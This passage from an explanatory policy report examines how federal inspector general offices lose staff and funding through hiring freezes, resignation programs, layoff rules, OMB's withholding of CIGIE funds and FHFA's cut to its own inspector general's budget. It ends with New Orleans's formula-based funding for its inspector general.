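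The individual amounts mostly fit that explanation. Compared with fiscal 2025, the EPA office's funding stayed the same, the postal office's rose by about 2% and the Transportation office's fell by 3%. These are too few offices to rule out special protection, but there is no obvious sign of it. The Homeland Security office is the clear exception, with an increase of about 17% in the bill. Lawmakers tied much of the office's money to detention and to the department's new funds, so concern about those subjects explains the increase better than concern about an unmet budget request.

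Disclosure also adds less information when the President proposes an obvious cut. A committee can see a cut from $149 million to $107.5 million by looking at last year's appropriation, without the initial request. The request is most informative when an office's work is growing and the President proposes a flat budget, as Horowitz complained in 2018, because then there is no visible cut. But a committee that starts from last year's figure is least likely to add money in these cases.

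The rule might still help in ways that are hard to observe. An agency head who knows that Congress will see the request may decide not to cut it. The Transportation Department did pass on its inspector general's full request, but that could be because disclosure deterred a cut or because the department thought the amount was reasonable. Disclosure also helps people outside government put pressure on Congress. For example, Piper used the Transportation office's objection to argue against the fiscal 2027 cuts. The rule is worth keeping even if it achieves only a little, because publishing a figure that already exists takes little effort.

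The fiscal 2019 budget included the requests of 11 offices and omitted those of 16, so a researcher could test the effect of publication by comparing how much Congress added to the President's figures for each group. If publication matters, Congress should have added more for the 11. This would be a crude test, because the agencies that published requests may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their budgets. It would be more convincing to follow the same offices over many years and compare the years with and without a published request.

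The Transportation office's final appropriation for fiscal 2027 will provide a little more evidence. An amount near $113 million would suggest that Congress again started from the previous year's budget. If Congress provides the full $116.5 million, the inspector general's objection probably made some difference, particularly if the committees mention it. If Congress provides $105 million, it will have accepted a cut despite the inspector general's warning, in the words the law prescribes, that the office could not do its job properly on that amount.

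## How can an office lose staff while its budget holds?

An inspector general's office can lose staff while its budget holds because employees can resign and a hiring freeze can prevent the office from replacing them, even if it has the money to do so. In 2025 the Trump administration froze most federal hiring and offered employees across the government months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Piper found that the average Cabinet department's inspector general office lost 10% of its staff in the administration's first year, although Congress did not let average funding fall. The Treasury Department's office lost 30% and the Energy Department's lost 23%.

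*Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts the Treasury office's staff at 224 in 2024 and 156 in 2026. The office's current budget of $48.4 million comes to about $310,000 per employee, compared with about $216,000 if it still had its 2024 staff. The office can spend some of the difference on other things, but the money is not much use for audits if it can't hire auditors.

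### Which staffing decisions belong to the inspector general?

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets inspectors general choose their own staff. Civil service pay rules still apply, however, so an inspector general can't outbid a private firm to keep an auditor.

For some purposes, the law treats the office as a separate agency headed by the inspector general. These include buyouts (payments to employees who agree to leave), certain retirement rules, and everything to do with the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers. So an agency head who wanted to reduce the number of auditors through buyouts would need the inspector general's cooperation.

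That list doesn't include layoffs. Chapter 35 of Title 5 covers layoffs and buyouts in separate subchapters, and section 406 mentions only the buyout subchapter. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, writes the detailed rules on layoffs. Its March 2026 proposal to change those rules cites sections 3502 and 3503, which are in the subchapter that section 406 leaves out. OPM's regulations, *5 CFR Part 351*, make each agency responsible for deciding when to fill, abolish or vacate positions.

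Together, these provisions suggest that the agency head decides whether to lay off an inspector general's staff, except perhaps the senior executives. An inspector general could reply that the power to employ necessary staff would mean little if the agency head could abolish their jobs, and that the law bars the agency head from stopping an audit. Both readings seem plausible. Congress could settle the matter by adding the layoff subchapter to the list in section 406.

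### Hiring freezes

President Trump froze civilian hiring on January 20, 2025, and in July extended the freeze to October 15. Agencies could not fill vacant posts or create new ones, regardless of how they were funded, according to OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze* (2025). An office with its own appropriation was therefore no freer to hire than one that shared its agency's account.

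At the EPA, the freeze affected 32 people at various stages of being hired by the inspector general's office, acting inspector general Nicole Murley told a House subcommittee, according to Axios' *Watchdogs raise IRA concerns as their offices bleed staff* (2025). The White House imposed the freeze, and neither the EPA nor Murley's office had decided that it needed fewer people.

The freeze had exemptions for national security, public safety, immigration enforcement and some benefit programs, but none for oversight. From July, a department head could approve other hires, such as a program manager, in writing and proceed one business day after sending OPM a copy. Inspectors general still had to work with OPM to determine which of their posts, such as auditors, were exempt.

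Keeping an inspector general's hiring out of the Secretary's hands can reasonably be justified, but OPM's director answers to the President, so this arrangement protected inspectors general from their agencies by making them more dependent on the White House. The administration had a precedent for a better arrangement. During Trump's 2017 freeze, officials counted inspectors general as agency leaders for decisions on exemptions, according to Defense One's *CIA, ODNI Get Exemption from Trump's Hiring Freeze* (2017).

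The 2025 rules also barred agencies from using outside contractors to get around the hiring freeze. That ruled out the most obvious way for an office to spend unused salary money on audits.

### Offers to leave

Under the deferred resignation program, employees could go on paid leave for months and then resign at the end of September 2025. Because they still drew salaries, an office could lose much of its working staff in the spring while its payroll barely changed until the autumn.

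By late February 2025, 39 employees of the Energy Department's office, or 13%, had accepted. Jonathan Black, one of the most senior officials left there, told the same House hearing about them two days before his own last day. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service, had 800 employees when fiscal 2025 began and about 680 by July. The inspector general's office attributed the fall to ordinary turnover and two rounds of resignation offers but did not say how many people had accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Watchdog Office Loses 15% of Workers Amid Wider Job Cuts* (2025).

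House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) collected similar accounts from several offices in a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Education Department's office had lost 20% of its staff since the start of fiscal 2024. It said resignations and early retirements had "decimated" the leadership of its technology services and left it with fewer auditors than at any time in decades. The main Treasury office expected to have 31% fewer employees than in 2024 because of the resignation program. Its staff fell by almost exactly that much, which is fairly good evidence that the program, rather than ordinary turnover, caused most of the loss.

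The White House designed the program, and individual employees decided whether to accept. But the Education office also lost people through buyouts and early retirement. The law gives inspectors general the agency head's role in both, so the office presumably took part in offering them. It may have had good reasons, since a buyout is kinder than a layoff. René Rocque, the acting inspector general, may also have felt unable to refuse, having taken over after Trump fired the previous one.

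### Layoffs

Inspectors general have probably lost far fewer people to layoffs than to resignations so far. In their August 2025 letter, House Oversight Committee Democrats still treated layoffs at these offices mainly as a threat. By February 2026, the committee's Democrats had issued a report blaming layoffs and the resignation program together for the loss of hundreds of employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). That combined total doesn't show how many people left because of each. The Education, Treasury and tax offices cited resignations, retirements and ordinary turnover for their own losses.

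The rules for future layoffs give inspectors general some protection. In a federal layoff, employees compete for the remaining jobs within a pool called a competitive area, and someone who loses a post can sometimes take one from a lower-ranked colleague in the same pool. The text of the rules on FindLaw, a legal reference site, predates changes that took effect in September 2026. It required each inspector general's office to have its own pool, so a program manager displaced elsewhere in the agency could not take an auditor's job there. But a separate pool does not limit how many jobs the agency abolishes.

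It isn't clear whether the separate pools survived the September changes. The March proposal rewrote the general definition of a pool, and its explanation of that change did not mention inspectors general. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from OPM's director, explains that an agency head or a headquarters designee now approves each pool, which can be any distinct unit on the organizational chart. If an agency abolishes every job in a pool within 180 days, it does not have to rank the employees. If an agency could define an inspector general's regional office as a pool, it might close the office this way.

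Kupor's guidance forbids agencies from drawing pools to target particular employees and from making retaliatory or politically motivated layoffs. OPM must approve any pool that an agency creates or materially changes in the 90 days before it sends layoff notices. But employees who think their agency broke the rules now appeal to OPM instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency that hears federal employment disputes. These safeguards therefore depend on OPM's willingness to rule against other parts of the administration.

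### Posts left empty

An office can also shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. The Justice Department's office had 560 positions in its fiscal 2026 budget, but Pasternak counted 500 employees there in 2026, down from 574 in 2024. Roughly one position in nine was therefore empty, although positions and headcount are not quite the same.

The hiring freeze probably explains some of those vacancies, but the inspector general may have had reasons to leave others open. The President has twice asked Congress to cut the office to about $107 million. If an inspector general fills every post and Congress then agrees to such a cut, the office will have to lay off people it has just trained, so a cautious manager would wait to hire. A proposed cut can therefore reduce an office's staff even in a year when Congress rejects it, and leaving the posts empty will look like the inspector general's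 own decision.

### Agency control over people and systems

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a more direct example of an agency interfering with the staff of an inspector general, in this case the intelligence community's. In May 2025, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats, it put the inspector general's acting general counsel on involuntary leave while she was trying to resolve disputes about the office's independence. The agency also placed in the inspector general's office a senior adviser who reportedly answered to the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, and it planned to give the adviser the counsel's duties.

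A separate law lets that inspector general choose the office's employees and counsel. The Democrats based much of their account on information from CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, but did not include the agency's explanation. If the account is right, no budget guarantee would have helped, because the office still had money for a lawyer and the agency was trying to decide who that would be.

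Smaller offices that use their agency's personnel department are vulnerable to hiring delays, which are less visible. The department can take months to advertise a post or process a new employee without ever refusing a request. Documented cases are hard to find, partly because a delay looks much the same whether or not anyone intends it.

Shared computer systems give agencies another kind of control over their inspectors general. An agency provides its inspector general with equipment and must by law give the office timely access to agency records. Yet in March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, told Congress that the department had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases. Pasternak lists systems for immigration enforcement, border screening and airline passenger checks, and one on the department's employees and contractors. Cuffari wrote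 that one refusal was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.

That was the department's choice, and section 406 offers a weak remedy. An inspector general who thinks an agency has unreasonably refused information must report the refusal to the agency head, who may have ordered it. The inspector general can also complain to Congress, as Cuffari did. Meanwhile, investigators who could have searched a database themselves must request records and wait, so the same number of people will finish fewer cases.

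Cuts elsewhere in the agency can have a similar effect, even without obstruction. Several inspector general offices told House Oversight Committee Democrats that agencies were taking longer to answer the offices' requests.

### How many people have the offices lost?

Inspector general offices as a whole lost about 12% of their employees between 2024 and early 2026, according to Pasternak's analysis of OPM workforce data. The table shows eight of the ten offices that Pasternak lists.

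| Inspector general's office | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treasury | 224 | 156 | −30% |
| Labor | 315 | 258 | −18% |
| Treasury, tax administration | 799 | 662 | −17% |
| Veterans Affairs | 1,179 | 990 | −16% |
| Defense | 1,874 | 1,616 | −14% |
| Justice | 574 | 500 | −13% |
| Health and Human Services | 1,544 | 1,359 | −12% |
| Homeland Security | 795 | 700 | −12% |

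The Homeland Security office had 95 fewer employees than in 2024, although lawmakers wanted to raise its fiscal 2026 funding by about 17%. Pasternak's count probably came too early to show whether the office can use that money to hire.

According to more recent figures from the Partnership for Public Service, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had lost 19% of its staff by the end of May 2026. The administration had not expected staffing to fall that far until the end of fiscal 2027, 16 months later. The Treasury office was down 31%, Education 28% and HUD 25%.

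The Partnership's average is higher than Pasternak's 12% partly because it weights each department equally, and some of the smaller offices lost the largest shares of their staff. Treasury's office, with 156 employees, counts as much as the one at Health and Human Services, with 1,359. Pasternak's figure is the better guide to how many people the government has lost, while the Partnership's better reflects the loss in a typical department.

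### Are the offices doing less oversight?

To measure output, the Partnership counted the audit and investigative reports that departments' offices listed in their twice-yearly reports to Congress. It compared the first half of fiscal 2026, from October 2025 to March 2026, with the average for 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Eleven departments' offices issued fewer audit reports and two issued more. The Education office's audit reports fell by 66%.

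These counts give equal weight to a review of one building and a review of a whole department. The Partnership sees little reason to think that offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports, but it did not measure the reports' scope or quality. A single office's numbers can also be small. All the inspectors general together issued 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2024, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, an average of about 15 per office every six months. Cabinet departments' offices issue more, but a few late reports could still noticeably change one department's percentage.

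Some data are missing too. By mid-August, the Homeland Security office had not released its report for the period, so the Partnership presumably could not count its work. The comparison of investigative reports covers only 11 of the 15 departments.

The 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 is a serious rival explanation for the fall in reports. It took up 24% of the half-year that the Partnership examined, so an office that closed completely for those days and otherwise worked at its usual pace would have issued roughly 24% fewer reports without losing any employees. That drop is nearly as large as the fall in investigative reports and larger than the fall in audit reports. The Partnership revised its analysis in August to account for the shutdown's effect on when the twice-yearly reports came out, but apparently did not adjust its counts of audit and investigative reports.

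But the shutdown can't easily explain why some offices did so much worse than others. The Treasury, Education and HUD offices lost the largest shares of their staff and also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, at 55%, 54% and 59%. If output depended only on the number of staff and the days they worked, losing 25% to 31% of staff and 24% of the days would reduce output by 43% to 48%, which is most, but not all, of the actual fall.

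The same calculation predicts a 38% fall for the average office, far more than the Partnership found. Most offices must therefore have kept some people working during the shutdown, caught up afterward or published work that was already nearly complete. If that was also true of the three worst-hit offices, something besides staff numbers and the shutdown reduced their output.

The offices may have protected required work at the expense of investigations, which is the explanation the Partnership favors. If half of an office's 100 employees do work that the law requires and 25 people leave, keeping that work fully staffed cuts the number available for everything else from 50 to 25. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but an office can't simply move criminal investigators onto financial audits, because their training differs from auditors'. The loss of experienced people may matter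 as much. Several of those who left the Education office were senior auditors.

Staff may also leave because their office has lost its leader. Trump fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general at Cabinet departments, according to the Partnership, and some of their successors have been political allies. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, 11 current and former employees described new inspectors general who had promoted the President and his appointees, contrary to their duty of independence. A new leader might open fewer sensitive investigations, and good investigators might leave as a result. But staff also left offices whose leaders Trump had not fired, such as the tax administration office, which lost 15% of its employees in 2025 under an acting head.

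The Education Department shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its inspector general's office lost 28% of its staff, and its audit reports fell by 66%. The department had also withheld documents and canceled interviews, according to a letter Rocque sent to Congress in May 2025. Trump replaced Rocque less than two weeks later. The staff loss alone is unlikely to have caused the fall in reports, and obstruction and the change of leadership probably contributed.

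The next twice-yearly reports should help show whether the shutdown was the main cause of the fall in output. They cover April to September 2026, when most departments had no shutdown, and should be public by late January 2027. If the average office's output returns to its earlier level with 19% fewer staff, the shutdown was probably the main cause.

Some inspectors general are much more positive about the past year. In July, an acting inspector general called this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the focus on fraud. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reported the Partnership's findings the same month, on July 29. The acting inspector general's optimism has some basis. In one week in June, the House passed 11 bills meant to reduce fraud in federal programs, and officials who want to be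 seen fighting fraud have a reason to cooperate with the people who investigate it.

Inspectors general also said that they were trying to prevent fraud rather than respond to it afterward. If so, part of the fall in investigative reports could reflect a change of approach, since advice that stops a bad payment does not produce an investigation. But prevention also takes staff, and greater interest in fraud has not yet stopped the offices from shrinking. That interest also may not help with the rest of an inspector general's work, such as examining whether senior officials have abused their authority. Acting inspectors general may be reluctant to criticize a President who can replace them.

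## Who can withhold the money once the budget is set?

OMB can withhold money that Congress has already appropriated, and some agency heads can withhold money from their own inspectors general. In October 2025, OMB refused to release the funds of CIGIE, the council shared by the inspectors general. CIGIE got some of its money back after seven weeks. In 2026, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which funds its inspector general's office from charges on the companies it regulates, gave the office about a third of what it had requested. At the end of October, the office was still preparing to lose most of its staff.

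### The cutoff of CIGIE's funds

In late September 2025, OMB told CIGIE that it would not apportion the council's money for fiscal 2026, which began on October 1. A government shutdown began the same day, but CIGIE could have operated through it because its funds are in a revolving account that does not expire at the end of the year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*. In a letter to OMB Director Russell Vought, House Oversight Democrats (2025) said OMB was withholding at least $28 million. Inspectors general had paid that money into the account from their own budgets, so OMB was denying them services they had already bought.

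The most visible of those services is web hosting. CIGIE runs Oversight.gov, which holds more than 34,000 inspector general reports and hosts the websites of 28 offices. Sharing a site makes sense for a small office, such as the Peace Corps's, but it meant that a single OMB decision put all 28 sites at risk. At least 15 of them went offline, along with their whistleblower hotlines. Visitors saw a notice attributing the outage to "a lack of apportionment of funds".

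The $28 million was only about 0.7% of total funding for inspectors general, but withholding it threatened the websites of roughly four in ten offices. Those offices included large ones with their own appropriations, such as Justice and Veterans Affairs, and even the inspector general for the Architect of the Capitol, an agency that belongs to Congress. OMB had not withheld the offices' own money, but they could not use it to turn CIGIE's servers back on.

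Many offices soon put up temporary sites, and Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee hosted hotline information. House Democrats complained that the temporary sites lacked the offices' reports and gave whistleblowers fewer ways to come forward confidentially. The cutoff probably harmed publishing, tip-offs and training more than the offices' main work of audits and investigations, which depends much less on the council.

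White House officials justified the decision in October by saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan and in some cases, have lied to the public". This was an odd reason to close CIGIE, because the council runs the body that reviews allegations of wrongdoing against inspectors general. OMB staff had told senators that the decision might be part of a review of the council's activities.

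Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate Appropriations and Judiciary Committees, objected before the money ran out. Both had championed the 2008 law that created CIGIE. In a letter of September 29 (Office of Senator Grassley, 2025), they asked Vought to tell them by October 3 who had made the decision, what legal authority OMB was relying on and when it would release the money. They saw no reason why the council could not keep running while OMB reviewed it, and they offered to work with Vought on reforms.

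OMB began to relent in October, when it released $5 million for the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a part of CIGIE that looks for fraud in emergency spending. Congress had approved an extra $88 million for the committee earlier in the year. On November 18 the senators announced that OMB would also release close to $4.3 million for the council itself, enough to keep it running until January 30, 2026, according to *White House restores funding for watchdog council* (Bogardus, 2025). If the $28 million was meant to last all year, OMB released about 15% of it to cover the next 20% of the year.

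The senators credited their own "continued outreach" for the release. They may be right, since the pandemic committee got its money while the government was still shut down. But OMB released CIGIE's money only days after the shutdown ended, and for exactly the period the new stopgap law covered, so it may simply have been treating CIGIE like everyone else.

The short release meant CIGIE would need another decision from OMB by the end of January, and Grassley said OMB would carry out a "programmatic review" of the council. In July 2026, a House bill proposed abolishing CIGIE, which would leave the 28 offices to host their own websites or find another provider.

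### Was OMB allowed to withhold the money?

House Democrats called the withholding illegal. Collins and Grassley more cautiously wrote that it was contrary to what Congress intended. The dispute is largely about the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated.

Under that act, a President who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. A President who wants only to delay spending must also notify Congress and have one of a few permitted reasons, such as preparing for contingencies or saving money through greater efficiency. Disagreement with a program is not a permitted reason. In 2020 GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that OMB had broken the act by withholding military aid for Ukraine for policy reasons.

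By that standard, the White House's statement hurt OMB's case. Refusing to fund inspectors general because they are partisan is a policy reason, and Collins and Grassley quoted OMB as calling the withholding a "policy decision". The review would have been a better defense, because OMB could have presented the delay as a search for savings. But OMB would still have needed to notify Congress, and furloughing an organization's staff is a poor way to assess how well it works.

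OMB could also have pointed out that the council's money does not expire, so even a long delay would not amount to a cut, as it would for an office with a one-year appropriation. But the council still could not pay its staff in October with money it might receive in November. Some Trump administration officials, including Vought, have gone further and argued that the 1974 act is unconstitutional.

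Even a strong legal argument may be of little practical use to an organization that has no money on October 1 and needs an answer within days. CIGIE can't easily sue OMB because both belong to the executive branch. GAO can sue under the 1974 act, but it must first report to Congress and wait. In a foreign aid case that same September, the Supreme Court provisionally accepted the administration's argument that the act prevents private groups from bringing one common kind of lawsuit to force the government to spend withheld money.

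### A housing regulator cuts its inspector general's budget

FHFA's inspector general gets its money through FHFA, which collects it from Fannie Mae and the other companies it supervises, so the inspector general does not have to wait for OMB. Before fiscal 2027, FHFA had always passed the money on in time, according to a September 30, 2026, letter to Congress from James Hodge, the acting head of the inspector general's office.

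Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quoted Hodge's letter at length when they wrote to FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, the next day. The office had requested $57.6 million for fiscal 2027, and Pulte was giving it $20 million. Hodge expected to cut the staff by 70% to 80% and to end essentially all criminal investigations.

The money fell short of the request by 65%, and timing can explain why the forecast is higher. At the rate in its request, the office would spend $4.8 million a month. If it kept everyone for two months while it arranged layoffs, it would have $10.4 million left for the other ten. That would cover about 22% of its planned spending for those months, so it would have to cut the other 78%. If it needed only one month, the cut would be 71%. Each further month of negotiation makes the layoffs larger, unless Pulte gives way.

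The office reports that its criminal enforcement work has produced more than 1,270 convictions and nearly $75 billion in monetary results since 2011. The dollar total probably includes large settlements from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, so it is a poor guide to what a year without investigators would cost now. The convictions are better evidence that the office was doing work someone else would have to take over.

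A month later, Pulte had still not restored the money. On October 30, Taylor and Prentice (2026) wrote in *Exclusive-Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says* that staff had received furlough notices and that as many as 80 people could lose their jobs. The office's leaders were talking to lawmakers about how to prevent this.

The same day, Congress received the office's twice-yearly report, which alleged that FHFA had refused to provide records for at least three evaluations. One concerned FHFA's oversight of a lender involved in defaulted loans on apartment buildings. The report called the budget cut "an extreme escalation" of FHFA's challenge to the office's independence. The office had not reported such interference in at least a decade.

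FHFA said the allegations were incorrect. A spokesperson said its staff had completed 56 document requests and attended 16 hour-long meetings for just three recent reviews. That suggests a fair amount of cooperation, but FHFA could have completed those requests and still refused the records that mattered most.

### Was the office too large?

FHFA said it was trying to "right-size" the inspector general's office and was not cutting oversight. It said the office took up 16% of FHFA's operating budget, compared with about 2% at other agencies, according to Raw Story's *Elizabeth Warren sparks Trump official meltdown after cornering him on watchdog purge* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report.

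The 16% figure is plausible, because in the fiscal 2025 figures that HousingWire reported, the office's 14% share of FHFA's assessments equals 16% of what was left for FHFA itself. The complaint also predates Pulte. In 2011 Edward DeMarco, then FHFA's acting director, told lawmakers that the office was growing larger than necessary, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA* (2011).

The office also looks expensive for its size. If 80 people are 80% of its staff, it has about 100 employees and is requesting roughly $576,000 for each, about twice the average across inspectors general. Vacant posts and contractors may explain some of the difference, but a committee could reasonably ask about it.

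The comparison with other agencies is less persuasive because much of the office's work has little to do with the size of FHFA. The office's agents investigate fraud involving companies that back most US mortgages and hold trillions of dollars in assets. FHFA's operating budget would be a sensible basis for comparison only if the office did nothing except audit FHFA's own staff and spending.

The 2% figure doesn't explain the new budget either. Based on fiscal 2025 numbers, 2% of FHFA's own share would be about $7 million, and $20 million is more than 5% of that share. If Pulte wanted a smaller office, he could have reduced it over several years through ordinary turnover. Hodge's office learned of the cut about a month before the fiscal year began, which left it little choice but to plan for layoffs.

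### Was the cut retaliation?

The office had already been involved in an investigation of Pulte's conduct. In 2025, Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations staff looked into whether he had improperly obtained the mortgage records of New York Attorney General Letitia James and other officials, according to The Real Deal's *Fired Fannie Mae investigators probed Bill Pulte’s mortgage fraud hunt* (2025). They passed the matter to FHFA's acting inspector general, Joe Allen, who sent a report to the federal prosecutors pursuing James for alleged mortgage fraud, at least partly because the report might help her defense. A judge later dismissed the charges against her, and Pulte denies obtaining any files improperly.

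Allen was out of his job by early November 2025, and the administration fired about a dozen of Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations officials around the same time. A letter to President Trump from the Office of Senator Reed (2025) cited a Reuters report that Allen had been about to tell Congress that FHFA was not cooperating with his office. The letter said the administration had given Congress no notice of his removal and no reason for it.

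Kurtz (2026), in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, sees the budget cut as continuing this retaliation. He also finds it suspicious that the cut came a week after the Wall Street Journal reported that Pulte had examined the mortgages of the Justice Department's Todd Blanche. But that story can't have prompted the cut, because FHFA had told the office about the cut several weeks earlier.

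The dispute over records is a more likely trigger. According to the office's report, its lawyer had been showing FHFA the laws that entitle the office to see "all records", and in mid-August the two sides seemed to reach an understanding. FHFA announced the cut two weeks later. The timing suggests a link, but an agency would normally settle its budget for the coming year around then anyway, and no document has emerged in which Pulte or his staff connect the cut to the dispute.

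Pulte had an obvious conflict of interest, whatever his motive. He sets the budget of the office that audits his agency, and he also chairs the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the office investigates and which help fund it.

Congress can also get information from GAO, whose budget Pulte does not control. GAO (2025) agreed in December 2025 to review whether FHFA and its employees had misused federal authority and resources, and expected to have staff available about four months later. But GAO mainly audits and does not run criminal cases, so it can't replace the investigators Hodge expects to lose.

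### Why the appropriations process gave little protection

FHFA's inspector general lacked the protections that most others had in the autumn of 2026, because Congress does not set the office's funding each year. The continuing resolution kept other offices at their fiscal 2026 funding levels, including those whose budgets the President wanted to cut by more than a quarter, but it did not require FHFA to transfer any money to its inspector general. The Impoundment Control Act also offered little protection, because it restricts the withholding of money that Congress has provided, and the office's money came from companies.

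The disclosure rule could not have revealed the cut in time. The President's budget came out in April 2026, and FHFA did not tell the office about the cut until around the end of August. Congress received Hodge's formal notice on September 30, the day before the new fiscal year began.

The senators therefore relied on the law governing FHFA's assessments. All 11 Democrats on the Banking Committee told Pulte that it requires FHFA to collect enough for the agency's "reasonable costs", including the inspector general's, and demanded the full $57.6 million. But the law tells FHFA to collect an amount "not exceeding" what is sufficient for its reasonable costs. That limit protects the companies from overcharging more clearly than it protects the inspector general. The word "reasonable" also gives a director a lot of discretion.

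A better argument might start from the work that $20 million can't pay for. Several laws require the office to conduct specific reviews, and a budget that makes those impossible is hard to call reasonable. The Inspector General Act also forbids an agency head to prevent an inspector general from carrying out an investigation. A budget that ends nearly all criminal investigations arguably does this, although a court might decide that setting a budget is different from blocking a case. The act gives an inspector general no obvious way to bring the question to court.

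Congress could still overrule Pulte by passing a law. He said on October 1 that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, was introducing a bill to reverse the cut. The bill would need Republican support because Warren's party was in the minority, and it would also need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hodge had written to the leaders of both parties on four committees, but only Democrats signed the letter to Pulte.

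### How the two cases compare

| | CIGIE | FHFA's inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the money | OMB | The agency that the office audits |
| Amount withheld | At least $28 million | $37.6 million of a $57.6 million request |
| Warning to the organization | Less than a week | About a month |
| Formal warning to Congress | Less than a week | One day |
| Who publicly demanded the money | Two Republican committee chairs, and Democrats | Democrats |
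| Result | About $4.3 million released after seven weeks | No money restored after a month |

CIGIE had more influential defenders. Collins chairs the committee that writes the annual spending bills, including the one that funds OMB, so Vought had a practical reason to listen to her. The law also gave her a simpler argument, that Congress had provided the money and OMB was refusing to release it. Pulte's critics had to argue about what counts as a reasonable cost.

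The damage from the CIGIE cutoff was also easier to see than the damage at FHFA, where nobody can identify the fraud cases that the inspector general will not open next year. A member of Congress could visit a CIGIE website that had been shut down and read there that OMB had not released the funds.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The FHFA dispute was also only a month old at the end of October. At that point CIGIE had been without most of its money for about as long and still hadn't got it back. But delay does more harm to the FHFA office. CIGIE's main websites were working again on the day the senators announced the release, whereas investigators who find other jobs in November probably won't return if the money is restored in January.

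### Should Congress take the money out of OMB's hands?

Congress could exempt funding for inspectors general and CIGIE from apportionment. Each office could then draw on its full appropriation as soon as the law took effect. OMB could not hold the money back, attach conditions to it or release it in small amounts.

The government would lose little from this change. Apportionment exists mainly to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends. Inspectors general spend most of their money on salaries, which are easy to predict, and overspending would still be illegal. OMB apportions even trivial sums, such as the $53,569 that OpenOMB's *Office of Inspector General* shows it approving for the Treasury Department's inspector general to oversee a program for homeowners. The law already lets OMB exempt some revolving funds that agencies use to serve one another, so an exemption for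 CIGIE's account would not be radical.

Inspectors general are part of the executive branch, so opponents could reasonably say that somebody in it should watch how they spend. Some have misused their positions, and OMB's reviews might catch waste. But OMB can review an office's spending without withholding its money, as Collins and Grassley pointed out. GAO and the congressional committees can examine the spending too.

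The larger problem is that an exemption from apportionment would restrain only OMB. It would have prevented the CIGIE cutoff, but not low budget proposals, hiring freezes or an agency's control of its inspector general's money. Congress has already exempted FHFA's assessments from apportionment, which left the money with the director, who turned out to be a greater threat than OMB. A badly drafted exemption could create the same problem for small offices that share their agency's account, since OMB's approval is sometimes the only outside check on how an agency head divides the money. The exemption should come with a separate account that only the inspector general can spend from.

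Congress could also keep apportionment but stop OMB from using it to cut off an office. OMB must generally apportion money at least 20 days before the fiscal year begins if the money will be available by then, but the law does not release the funds automatically if OMB misses that deadline. Congress could require that an inspector general receive a quarter of the year's money at the start of each quarter unless OMB has approved a faster schedule. This would preserve a check on overspending, and it might attract more support than a full exemption because it would take less power from the President.

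Offices that depend on assessments need a different rule. In 2026, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee proposed one for another regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. Their bill would set a minimum amount and make the transfer compulsory and automatic, according to American Banker's *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*. The bill had little chance of passing the Senate, and Congress could later change any minimum set by law, just as it had halved the bureau's funding the year before.

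The rule for FHFA could be fairly simple. The agency would have to transfer at least the previous year's amount on October 1. A director who wanted to transfer less would have to explain why to the committees several months earlier and get Congress's approval. Under it, Pulte could still have argued that the office was too big, and he might have persuaded Congress to shrink it, but Hodge's staff would have kept working in the meantime.

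## Do budgets fixed by formula protect a watchdog better?

Budgets fixed by formula give a watchdog some extra protection, but less than it seems. A formula sets an office's budget as a share of a larger sum, so officials who dislike the office's findings can't cut its money just by proposing a smaller number. They have to change the law, refuse to pay, or calculate the share in a way that makes it smaller. New Orleans, Chicago and Palm Beach County in Florida have all funded their inspectors general by formula. The formula helped the New Orleans office recover missing money. In Palm Beach County, it led to a lawsuit that the county lost.

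Most federal inspectors general have no such minimum. The 2008 disclosure rule publishes their requests but does not guarantee any of the money.

### New Orleans: a share of the general fund

In October 2008, New Orleans voters amended the city charter to guarantee money for the inspector general and the Ethics Review Board. The amendment, quoted by City Ethics, gave the two bodies a combined minimum of 0.75% of the operating budget of the General Fund, the city's main account, and barred the mayor from vetoing the appropriation. The inspector general's own share has been 0.55% since 2016, according to the New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *History Of The OIG*. The city's police monitor split from the office that year.

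The General Fund budget for 2026 was $799.75 million, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Budget, Audit, and Board of Review Committee Meeting* summary. The inspector general's share is therefore:

0.0055 × $799,750,000 = $4,398,625

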